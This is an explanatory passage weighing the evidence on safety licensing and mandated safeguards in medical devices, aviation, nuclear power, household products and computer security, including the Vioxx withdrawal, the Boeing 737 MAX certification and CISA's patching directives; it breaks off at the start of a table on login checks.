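Every new drug in the United States needs full approval, so researchers have no similar group of unreviewed drugs for comparison. Medical devices allow a better comparison because the FDA reviews some more strictly than others. High-risk devices, such as implanted pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, usually need only 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show, often with laboratory tests alone, that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Most low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review. The average cost is $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for 510(k) clearance, according to industry estimates.

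In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined how devices in the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious injury or death had reached the market. Eighty had come through 510(k) clearance, which is a lighter review than full approval, 21 had come through full approval, and eight had needed no review. The researchers concluded that 510(k) clearance needed reform.

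But most devices take the lighter route, 510(k) clearance. Maisel, in *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, counted 48,402 clearances between 1996 and 2009. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared by this route from 2008 to 2017 and 310 that it fully approved. Within nine years, makers recalled about 13 per cent of the cleared devices and 32 per cent of the fully approved ones. The most serious recalls affected 0.9 per cent of the cleared devices and 5.8 per cent of the fully approved ones.

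Recall rates cannot show which route is better at preventing harm. The FDA sends the riskiest devices through full approval and monitors them more closely afterwards, so they would have more recalls even if the review made each one safer. Makers can also modify an approved device many times, and the database counts a recall of any modified version against the original.

One weakness of the lighter route is that a new device can inherit a fault from the one it resembles. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* cites research on the most serious recalls from 2017 to 2021. Of 127 recalled devices whose predecessors researchers could identify, 44 per cent were cleared because they resembled a device that was itself the subject of such a recall.

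Changes to the rules for a given type of device allow a fairer test. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA moved to a less strict category with similar types that it did not move. After a move from full approval to 510(k) clearance, patent filings and applications to the FDA tripled, and many more firms entered the market. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly. When the FDA removed the need for clearance, adverse events fell, as did the prices of procedures using the devices, by 25 per cent. Rogers suggests that firms took more care because they had lost the protection from lawsuits that FDA review had given them.

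The FDA had years of experience with these devices before relaxing the rules, and it chose some of them because they had caused few problems. The results are good evidence for easing licensing requirements for familiar products, but they cannot show what would happen if a regulator waived testing for a new kind of implant.

For newer, riskier devices the evidence favours more testing. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. From 2004 to 2013 European rules required evidence of safety, and the FDA also required evidence of effectiveness. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11, and stents used in both regions reached Europe 10 months sooner. Researchers had published a trial for 20 per cent of the stents sold only in Europe, compared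 with 85 per cent of those approved in the United States.

European hospitals came to use stents more, and more steadily, when those stents were in American trials, but not when they weren't. Grennan and Town inferred that Europeans were learning from trials that the FDA required. They found almost no learning from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. In their model, the American rules were about as strict as they should be, while Europe would have gained 5 to 8 per cent in total benefit from trials at least six months longer. If monitoring after sale could teach doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost, the gain would be 19 per cent.

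The European Union agreed stricter device rules in 2017. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested until recently mainly on companies' own accounts. A new economic model supports this claim by showing that a longer review uses up part of a device's patent life.

Licensing also puts an extra burden on whoever goes first. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than later entrants. That delay adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. The novelty of the technology made little difference, but approval was much faster once the FDA had published guidelines on what evidence it wanted. The delay seems to arise largely because the agency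 and the company have to work out the tests as they go. Small firms, which can least afford the delay, were less likely to go first.

### A drug that passed

Even careful trials can miss a drug's harms, as they did with rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. Most patients in the trials before approval took it for weeks or months, and the trials were not designed to detect heart attacks.

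In 2000 Merck reported a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, in which 0.4 per cent of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added a warning to rofecoxib's label in 2002, and doctors continued to prescribe the drug to millions of people. In September 2004 Merck withdrew it after a trial against a placebo, which could not have had a protective effect. That trial found 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on the placebo.

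A doubled risk of a fairly common event is hard to detect in a short trial. With 1,000 patients in each group for six months, those rates would produce about four cases on the placebo and seven or eight on the drug, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The added risk also seemed to appear only after about 18 months of use, longer than most early trials lasted.

Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so few doctors would have suspected the arthritis drug rofecoxib or reported it. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, and his colleagues found the link by searching the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan. In 2005 they estimated in *The Lancet* that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order studies and label changes after approval, and told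 it to build a system that searches health records for such links instead of relying on doctors to report them.

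## How do aviation and nuclear power combine licences with mandated safeguards?

Aviation and nuclear regulators have long had more power over products already in use than the FDA had when Merck was selling Vioxx. They license both a design, before anyone uses it, and the people who operate it. After an accident, or when a better device appears, they can order changes to machines already in service.

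### Licences for designs, airlines and crews

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, dates from 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes its two main approvals for manufacturers. A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts, and a production certificate allows the maker to build copies. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate. To earn a type certificate, the maker shows by analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets each applicable rule. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every result, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf.

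Airlines and crews need licences too. Regulators can withdraw an airline's permission to fly or bar a foreign airline, as the European Union did with Indonesia's Lion Air from 2007 to 2016. After a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people near Buffalo in 2009, the US Congress raised the usual minimum for an airline co-pilot to 1,500 flying hours, although both pilots in that crash had more than that.

The FAA can require changes to aircraft already in service in two ways. An airworthiness directive orders owners to correct an unsafe condition in a particular type of aircraft, engine or part, and an affected aircraft may not fly until it complies. An operating rule can require new equipment on a whole class of aircraft, even if nothing is wrong with them. A retrofit can reach nearly all airliners within a few years because there are few airlines, they already need permission to operate, and they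 bring their aircraft in for regular maintenance. NHTSA's braking rule, by contrast, applies only to new cars and will take decades to reach the whole fleet.

### Warning crews about the ground

For decades, crews regularly flew working aircraft into mountains or water that they had not seen. In the late 1960s an engineer named Don Bateman began developing the ground proximity warning system to prevent these crashes. It used a radio altimeter, which measures height with a beam pointed downwards, and sounded an alarm if the ground was approaching too fast. A few airlines installed it voluntarily. On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet without the system hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA required the system on large airliners that same month.

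The first version could not detect a cliff ahead, so it sometimes gave only a few seconds' warning. It also raised so many false alarms that crews often ignored it, according to *Breaking the Chain*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. In 1995 an American Airlines jet that carried the required device hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. By then Bateman's team had developed an enhanced version, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the world's terrain and can warn much earlier.

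Two government-commissioned studies concluded that the enhanced warning system could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the terrain crashes they examined from 1985 to 1995. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) required it on turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, but exempted skydiving and crop-dusting flights, where pilots can see the ground and would get constant false alarms. The rule also corrected a mistake from the 1970s, when the FAA left many propeller-driven turbine aircraft out of its rules because it thought they could climb away from danger more easily. Those aircraft accounted for 33 of the 44 crashes in one of the two studies.

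| Type of accident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jets hitting terrain, North America and western Europe | 1 per 830,000 flights (1965–74) | 1 per 91 million flights (1995–2002) |
| Jets hitting terrain, rest of the world | 1 per million flights (1965–74) | 1 per 1.6 million flights (1995–2002) |
| Mid-air collisions involving jet airliners, worldwide | About 1 per 10 million flight hours (1970) | About 1 per 100 million flight hours (mid-2000s) |

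The rate of terrain crashes fell about 110-fold in the regions that adopted the warning systems most widely and by less than half elsewhere. Bateman attributed part of the gap to compulsory equipment in the first group, according to FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall*. But poorer regions also had weaker air traffic control and less money for training, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the devices. The 2000 rule had also barely taken effect by 2002, so most of the improvement in the table must have come from the older device, voluntary adoption of the new one and other changes.

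Other comparisons have similar problems. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) cites a study of 156 terrain crashes from 1988 to 1994, in which 75 per cent of the aircraft had no warning device. That suggests the devices worked, but a firm estimate of their effect would also need the share of all flights that lacked one. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that fatal terrain crashes were 87 per cent less frequent on third-generation jets, which date from the 1980s, than on second-generation jets. It attributes the drop to electronic navigation displays and flight computers as well as terrain warnings.

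Manufacturers have also improved safety without a mandate. The fourth generation of jets, which began with the Airbus A320 in 1988, has software that stops pilots from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits. No regulator had required this software, and airlines bought the aircraft because they were economical as well as safe. The rate of fatal accidents in which crews lost control was 91 per cent lower than in the third generation.

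In about 2007 a spokesman for Honeywell, which makes the enhanced system, said that no aircraft equipped with it had ever hit terrain in this way. In 2010 an Airblue jet with the system hit hills near Islamabad after its captain failed to respond to repeated warnings, and 152 people died. Private flying has improved less than airline flying. NBAA (2026), a business aviation association, credits the technology with a 98 per cent fall in airline terrain crashes over two decades, but counts 114 deaths in 38 accidents involving turbine aircraft from 2017 to 2025.

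### Keeping aircraft apart

The Grand Canyon collision prompted research into a device to warn pilots about other aircraft. Two more collisions followed, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. In 1987 Congress ordered the FAA to require such a device on airliners with more than 30 seats, and later set the end of 1993 as the final deadline. The UN's aviation body required it worldwide in 2003.

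*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes a device that sends a radio signal once a second to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The device calculates each aircraft's distance from the time its reply takes. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, it alerts the crew to look for traffic. If the danger grows, then 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision it tells them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

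This device cannot account for all of the tenfold fall in the collision rate since 1970, because airlines first used it in 1990 and air traffic control had also acquired better radar and procedures. How much it helps depends heavily on how pilots respond. Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory monitored the Boston area for eight months and found that only 13 per cent of pilots told to climb did so as quickly and steeply as the software assumes. Another 63 per cent responded more weakly, and 24 per cent moved the wrong way, some probably because they could see the other aircraft and judged that they were safe.

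Moving against a collision-avoidance device's instruction can be fatal. In July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging over Überlingen, Germany. The Russian crew's device told them to climb, but a controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own device and also descended. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. The software could reverse its instructions in an emergency, but its calculations treated the Russian plane as climbing, so it predicted a safe gap until shortly before the collision.

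European researchers estimated that this flaw might cause a collision in Europe once every four years. They designed a correction that checks what the aircraft is actually doing, and the European Union later required the new version on all airliners by December 2015. A mandate that permanently specified the original device would have kept the flaw in use.

Below 1,000 feet, the system also gives no instructions to climb or descend, because they could be false alarms or send an aircraft into the ground. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. The regional jet had the mandated device, which warned its crew of traffic but could not give instructions for avoiding it at that height.

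Airbus put the worldwide rate of fatal jet accidents in 2025 at 0.09 per million flights, compared with 0.39 in 2005. The 2025 figure leaves out the Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause. Including it would raise the rate to about 0.11. Regulators also learn from investigations what to require next, and the airlines' trade body IATA warned that late investigations were holding back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

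### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat in a different position from those of earlier 737s and could make the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

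The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots fought it until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board.

The fullest account of the approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff from about 600,000 pages of records. Because the MAX was the twelfth variation on a design the FAA first certified in 1967, Boeing could apply to amend the old type certificate and did not need a new one. The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern system that helps pilots prioritise alarms, after the company argued that the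 expense made it impractical.

In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, a company test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

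Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds in March 2016. Within hours, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know that the system had become more powerful. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have led to closer scrutiny. Later that year, Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA, and 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure".

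An approval process should have caught software that could turn a single sensor failure, an ordinary event, into a crash. Some observers blamed the pilots and the airlines' maintenance, and such failures did contribute to the Lion Air crash, but they don't excuse the design. Lion Air had installed a faulty second-hand sensor from a licensed repair shop in Florida, whose licence the FAA later revoked. The day before the crash, an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit saved the same aircraft by telling the crew to cut power to the control that MCAS was moving, but the captain did not record this in the log.

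After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond but did not mention MCAS. That December, the agency estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not corrected, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

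The agency then issued a directive that, from November 2020, let American airlines fly the MAX again only after installing software that compares both sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had worked to avoid. The House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft was "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America's coverage of the House report.

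That December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each individual company employee who acts on its behalf, and must check the assumptions behind a critical new feature before it delegates the work of certifying it. The Act kept delegation because the agency still lacked the staff to do everything itself.

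The production certificate also let the FAA limit Boeing's output after a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024. The agency capped production at 38 of the aircraft a month until Boeing's quality control improved, and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. The power to set equipment standards would not, on its own, have allowed the FAA to do this.

### Licensing a reactor and changing it later

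American nuclear plants traditionally needed two licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one to build and one to operate. Since 1989 a company has been able to apply for both together. The applicant submits a detailed safety analysis showing how the plant would cope with specified accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. This resembles the safety cases that some people propose for AI, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out. Reactor operators need personal licences, and NRC inspectors work full-time at every plant.

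In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Because of misleading instruments, the operators thought the reactor had too much cooling water, so they reduced the supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held almost all the radioactivity, and people nearby received a smaller dose on average than they would from a chest X-ray. The NRC issued no more operating licences until 1980. It then required clearer control rooms, better instruments, more simulator training and emergency plans for the surrounding area.

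Plant owners complained that the NRC was adding requirements without weighing their cost. In 1985 the agency tightened its backfit rule, which governs when it can impose new requirements on existing plants. The NRC must normally show that a change would bring a "substantial increase" in protection and that the increase justifies the cost. This test does not apply to measures essential to adequate protection of the public, and in 1987 a federal court ruled that the NRC could not consider cost when deciding which measures are essential.

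The expected benefit of a retrofit is roughly:

*Δf* × *T* × *D*

Here *Δf* is the reduction in the yearly chance of a severe accident, *T* is the number of years the plant will keep running, and *D* is the damage such an accident would do. If a device cuts the chance by 1 in 100,000 a year at a plant with 30 years left, and an accident would cost $100 billion, the device is worth about $30 million, ignoring discounting. If engineers have underestimated the hazard and the true reduction is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $300 million. An accident elsewhere can suddenly change this estimate, which helps explain why regulators order so many safeguards soon after one.

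In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima plant in Japan, which was designed for waves of about 6 metres. The plant lost power and three reactors melted down. A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool a reactor without outside power. It also required stronger vents at plants with containment designs similar to Fukushima's, and better gauges in the pools that hold used fuel. The NRC treated the main order, on portable equipment, as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost.

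The owners also had to recalculate their flood and earthquake risks. NRC staff proposed a rule to make plants protect the new equipment against these updated hazards, but in 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to drop that requirement and deal with plants individually. The majority thought a general requirement had not met the backfit test. The backfit rule can prevent wasteful retrofits, but it can also block a useful one when the risk is hard to estimate.

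### Low deaths and high costs

Nuclear power causes few deaths for the electricity it produces. The research website Our World in Data puts the rate at 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with 2.8 for gas and 24.6 for coal, which kills mostly through air pollution. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima but not all the cancer deaths that Chernobyl may eventually cause. Adding the 9,000 such deaths that the World Health Organization estimated for the most affected countries would raise it to about 0.12. Licensing is probably part of the reason the rate is low, but there is no group of unlicensed reactors for comparison.

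Critics argue that regulation made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal and gas instead. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, compared construction costs in seven countries. Costs fell as companies gained experience, then began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. Lang calculated that if the early trends had continued, nuclear power would cost about a tenth as much today and would have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. The estimate of deaths avoided is an upper limit because it assumes that costs would have kept falling for decades. The calculation also cannot separate the effect of licensing from that of other causes, such as public opposition.

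Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, traced more than half of the increase in the cost of building American plants between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. These findings weaken the case for blaming the regulator for rising costs, though safety rules can themselves create supervision and paperwork.

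The licensing review does not appear to have been the main delay for the newest American reactors, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took nearly four years to license them, from 2008 to 2012. Construction continued until 2023 on one unit and 2024 on the other, and the cost more than doubled to about $35 billion.

Politicians have nevertheless concentrated on licensing. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to speed up reviews and cut fees for advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits.

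Cutting a four-year review to 18 months would save about two and a half years, provided that the review was what held the reactor up. A reactor of Vogtle's size would produce about 22 terawatt-hours in that time. At the rates above, that would prevent about 60 deaths if it replaced gas and more than 500 if it replaced coal. About 2,300 people died as a result of the Fukushima evacuation. A faster review for a reactor replacing gas would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented only if it raised the chance of a similar disaster over the reactor's life by more than about 1 in 38. The NRC's goal is to keep the chance of any core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 170 over 60 years, so the case for speed is strong when measured in deaths alone.

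The calculation leaves out the contaminated land, the cost of the clean-up and the public's reaction. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, and electricity prices rose. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimated that people then used less heating in cold weather and that this killed more people than the accident itself. A hurried approval that ended in an accident could therefore keep far more reactors out of use than a slow review does.

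## What have safeguard mandates done in homes and in computer security?

Medicine cabinets and smoke alarms aren't regularly inspected the way airliners are, so household safeguards depend much more on what people do with them. Computer security has the further difficulty that attackers try to get around the safeguards.

### Medicine bottles that resist children

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 let American regulators require packaging that young children struggle to open. *Chasing red herrings* quotes the legal definition, which requires a package to be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but not difficult for normal adults. The test is a performance standard: at least 85 per cent of a panel of children aged about four must fail to open the package in five minutes, and at least 80 per cent must still fail after a demonstration and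 five more minutes.

Child-resistant packaging rules covered aspirin from 1972 and oral prescription drugs from 1974. In 1996 Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimated their effect on deaths of children under five from prescription drugs. He used a regression on annual deaths from 1964 to 1992, adjusting for medicine use and long-term trends in child deaths. After 1974, the death rate was about 45 per cent lower than the model predicted without the packaging. The Los Angeles Times article *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) puts the total at about 460 lives saved, or roughly 24 a year.

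CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* puts the figure at about 700 when it includes aspirin. Every state got the packaging at the same time, so these estimates have no comparison group and depend on a model of what would have happened without it. Poison control centres were also spreading in those years and may have saved some of those lives.

In *The Lulling Effect*, the economist Kip Viscusi (1984) applied Peltzman's argument about drivers to the home. He argued that parents might leave a stiff cap off the bottle, or leave the bottle within reach because it seemed "child proof". He found no clear extra fall in aspirin poisonings after the rule. He also estimated that about 3,500 more children a year were poisoned by other painkillers, which did not yet need the caps. But families were switching from aspirin to those painkillers at the time, which would have raised the number of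 poisonings from them even if parents were as careful as before. Viscusi also counted all poisonings, most of them minor, while Rodgers counted deaths.

Some evidence suggests that parents defeat the caps. CDC, the US public health agency, reported that in one group of child poisonings, someone had failed to resecure the cap in 18 per cent of cases and had moved the medicine to another container in 25 per cent. These figures show how the safeguard fails, but not whether it made people more careless. One cause of the problem was that older people often left the old caps off, so in 1995 the CPSC changed the adult test panel from people aged 18 to 45 to people aged 50 to 70. Packages now have to be easy enough for older people to use.

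According to *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, more than half of child poisonings still involve medicine in compliant packaging. One would expect this if the packaging is common and prevents some poisonings but not all. If 70 per cent of medicines had child-resistant caps and the caps prevented 45 per cent of poisonings, about 56 per cent of the remaining poisonings would involve medicine with the caps. The review describes the packaging as a way to delay a child until an adult notices.

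### Smoke alarms with dead batteries

American building codes began to require smoke alarms in new homes in the 1970s, and many states and cities later extended the requirement to existing homes. Fewer than 10 per cent of homes had an alarm in 1975 and about 95 per cent did by 2000. Deaths in home fires fell from more than 5,000 a year around 1980 to fewer than 3,000 in recent years.

Alarms did not cause the whole fall in fire deaths, because fewer people now smoke and furniture is harder to set alight. Deaths per reported fire are also no lower than in 1980, so the improvement came from a drop in reported fires. Alarms may have contributed to that drop by waking people in time to put out small fires themselves.

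The National Fire Protection Association, which writes model fire codes, finds that the death rate per reported fire is 55 to 60 per cent lower in homes with a working alarm. People who maintain their alarms probably take other precautions too, so the alarms may account for only part of the difference.

Many smoke alarms don't work. A national survey in 1992 found at least one alarm in 88 per cent of homes, but in a fifth of those homes none worked, so only about 70 per cent of homes had a working alarm. People often take the battery out after a false alarm from cooking, or don't replace it when it runs out. California and New York have since required battery-powered alarms sold there to have sealed batteries that last ten years.

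Two programmes that gave away smoke alarms got very different results. In the 1990s, public health workers in Oklahoma City handed out about 10,000 in a district with many fire injuries. Injuries there fell by about 80 per cent over four years but rose slightly in the rest of the city. In London, researchers gave about 20,000 alarms to randomly chosen deprived neighbourhoods and found no reduction in fires or injuries, mainly because few households had installed and maintained the alarms. The London result is stronger evidence because of the random assignment. It suggests that a law that puts alarms into homes may do little unless someone also makes sure they are installed and working.

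### Deadlines for flaws that attackers already use

Software makers publish tens of thousands of security flaws a year, far more than most organisations can fix. In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, ordered agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to have used, by set dates. The order, *BOD 22-01*, created a public catalogue of these flaws. A flaw enters the catalogue if it has an identification number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and a fix is available. CISA chose this focus because attackers had used less than 4 per cent of all known flaws.

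Agencies normally had six months to fix a flaw given an ID number before 2021 and two weeks to fix a newer one. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not repair a system had to take it off the network. The directive did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of listed flaws that federal agencies left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent. It fell by 31 per cent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to obey the directive. If the agencies would otherwise have improved only as much as these volunteers, the directive cut long exposures by about 59 per cent (1 − 0.28 ÷ 0.69). Agencies also had CISA's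 monitoring tools, so the deadlines may not account for the whole reduction.

The security ratings company Bitsight provides an outside check. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports scans of the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations for about a fifth of the listed flaws. Half of the detected cases were fixed within 175 days, compared with 621 days for flaws not on the list. Organisations met CISA's deadline only 40 per cent of the time on average, but the agencies that had to comply were 63 per cent more likely to meet it. If the average for everyone else is close to 40 per cent, agencies met the deadline about 65 per cent of the time.

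Individual agencies could still be far behind. In *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk* (2025), the department's inspector general found 9,384 listed vulnerabilities that staff had not fixed within the mandated time. The department also had no inventory of its systems that were reachable from the internet.

These figures measure repairs, not break-ins. By CISA's figures, attackers use half of exploited flaws within two days of disclosure, so a two-week deadline often comes after the first attacks. Fixing the flaw still protects against later ones, but nobody has published a comparison showing that the directive led to fewer successful attacks on federal agencies. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) also notes that there is little data on the effects of such mandates.

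Outside government, organisations are falling behind on fixing flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which covers the telecoms company's annual study of breaches, reports that organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of listed flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Exploited flaws also overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the study's 19 years.

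The main reason seems to be the growing workload. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from the security company Qualys showing that detected instances of listed flaws rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. If the percentages above apply to those instances, organisations made about 22 per cent more repairs while the workload grew by 78 per cent.

In June 2026 CISA replaced the directive with one that ranks flaws by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. The least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*,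 only 1 per cent of flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60 per cent could wait. CISA said it made the change partly because AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. The timelines take effect on 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet.

### Banning the password "admin"

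In 2016 malicious software called Mirai took over several hundred thousand cameras, routers and other connected devices by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. Its operators then used the devices to flood websites with traffic, and one attack that October made many major sites unreachable for hours.

California responded with a law that took effect in January 2020. Under it, a connected device that people can log in to from outside their home network must have a password unique to that device, or make the owner set a new one before first use. Britain's rules, in force since April 2024, ban universal default passwords in consumer devices. They also require makers to publish a contact for people who find a flaw and to state how long they will provide security updates. A company that breaks the British rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue,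 whichever is higher.

Unique passwords block the method that Mirai used and cost manufacturers little. But no published evaluation appears to show that either law reduced the number of hijacked devices or account takeovers. Any reduction would be hard to measure, because old devices stay in use for years and manufacturers may sell the same improved model everywhere, which would leave researchers without a comparison group. Attackers can also use a hijacked camera in one country to attack a website in another, so Britain would get only part of the benefit of its law.

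### Europe's reporting duty

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of nearly all products with digital components to design them securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and fix new flaws during a stated support period. Makers of most products will assess their own compliance, but some of the most sensitive products will need an outside assessment.

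The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a single online platform to national response teams and to ENISA. The duties are less than three months old, so it is too early to know whether they have reduced harm.

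Sistany sees a gap in the duty to report, which begins when somebody exploits a flaw. A company that finds a flaw itself, rates it as serious and ships the product anyway has nothing to report. In Sistany's view, even the 2027 rules on handling flaws mainly require companies to have a process, and do not show the regulator what a company decided about a particular flaw before a release. A compliance specialist objected that companies will fix flaws early to avoid reporting them. Sistany accepts that the incentive exists, but replies that it changes which flaws engineers fix first without giving them time to fix more.

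Requiring companies to report every flaw they know about could backfire, since the easiest way to comply would be to stop looking for flaws. CISA avoids this problem with federal agencies because its monitoring tools automatically report flaws in the agencies' systems. No regulator has similar access to software companies.

### An opponent who changes method

Drivers may take a few more risks when they wear seat belts, but the forces in a collision at a given speed are the same as they were in 1968, so a measurement of how well belts work stays useful for decades. Computer attackers, unlike car crashes, adapt to get around safeguards. In 2017, a year after Mirai, security researchers found a network of hijacked devices called Reaper that used known software flaws instead of default passwords.

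A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If a weakness accounts for a share *p* of successful attacks, a safeguard stops a fraction *e* of those, and a fraction *d* of the attackers it stops succeed some other way, the total number of attacks falls by:

*p* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose default passwords account for 40 per cent of hijacked devices and a ban stops 90 per cent of those attacks. Hijackings fall by 36 per cent if the attackers give up, but by only 18 per cent if half of them find another method. This displaced share, *d*, is close to zero for seat belts. In computer security it is rarely known, and it can rise after the law has passed.

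Attackers do not always switch to other targets, because switching takes time, skill or money. The European Union has required new cars since 1998 to have an immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without a coded key. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard found that thieves in the Netherlands turned to older cars without the device. Even after counting those extra thefts, the rule cut car theft by roughly 40 to 50 per cent.

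Simple measures also stop many attacks on online accounts. In 2019 Google published the share of attempted takeovers that different login checks had blocked.

| Extra check at login | Automated attacks | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
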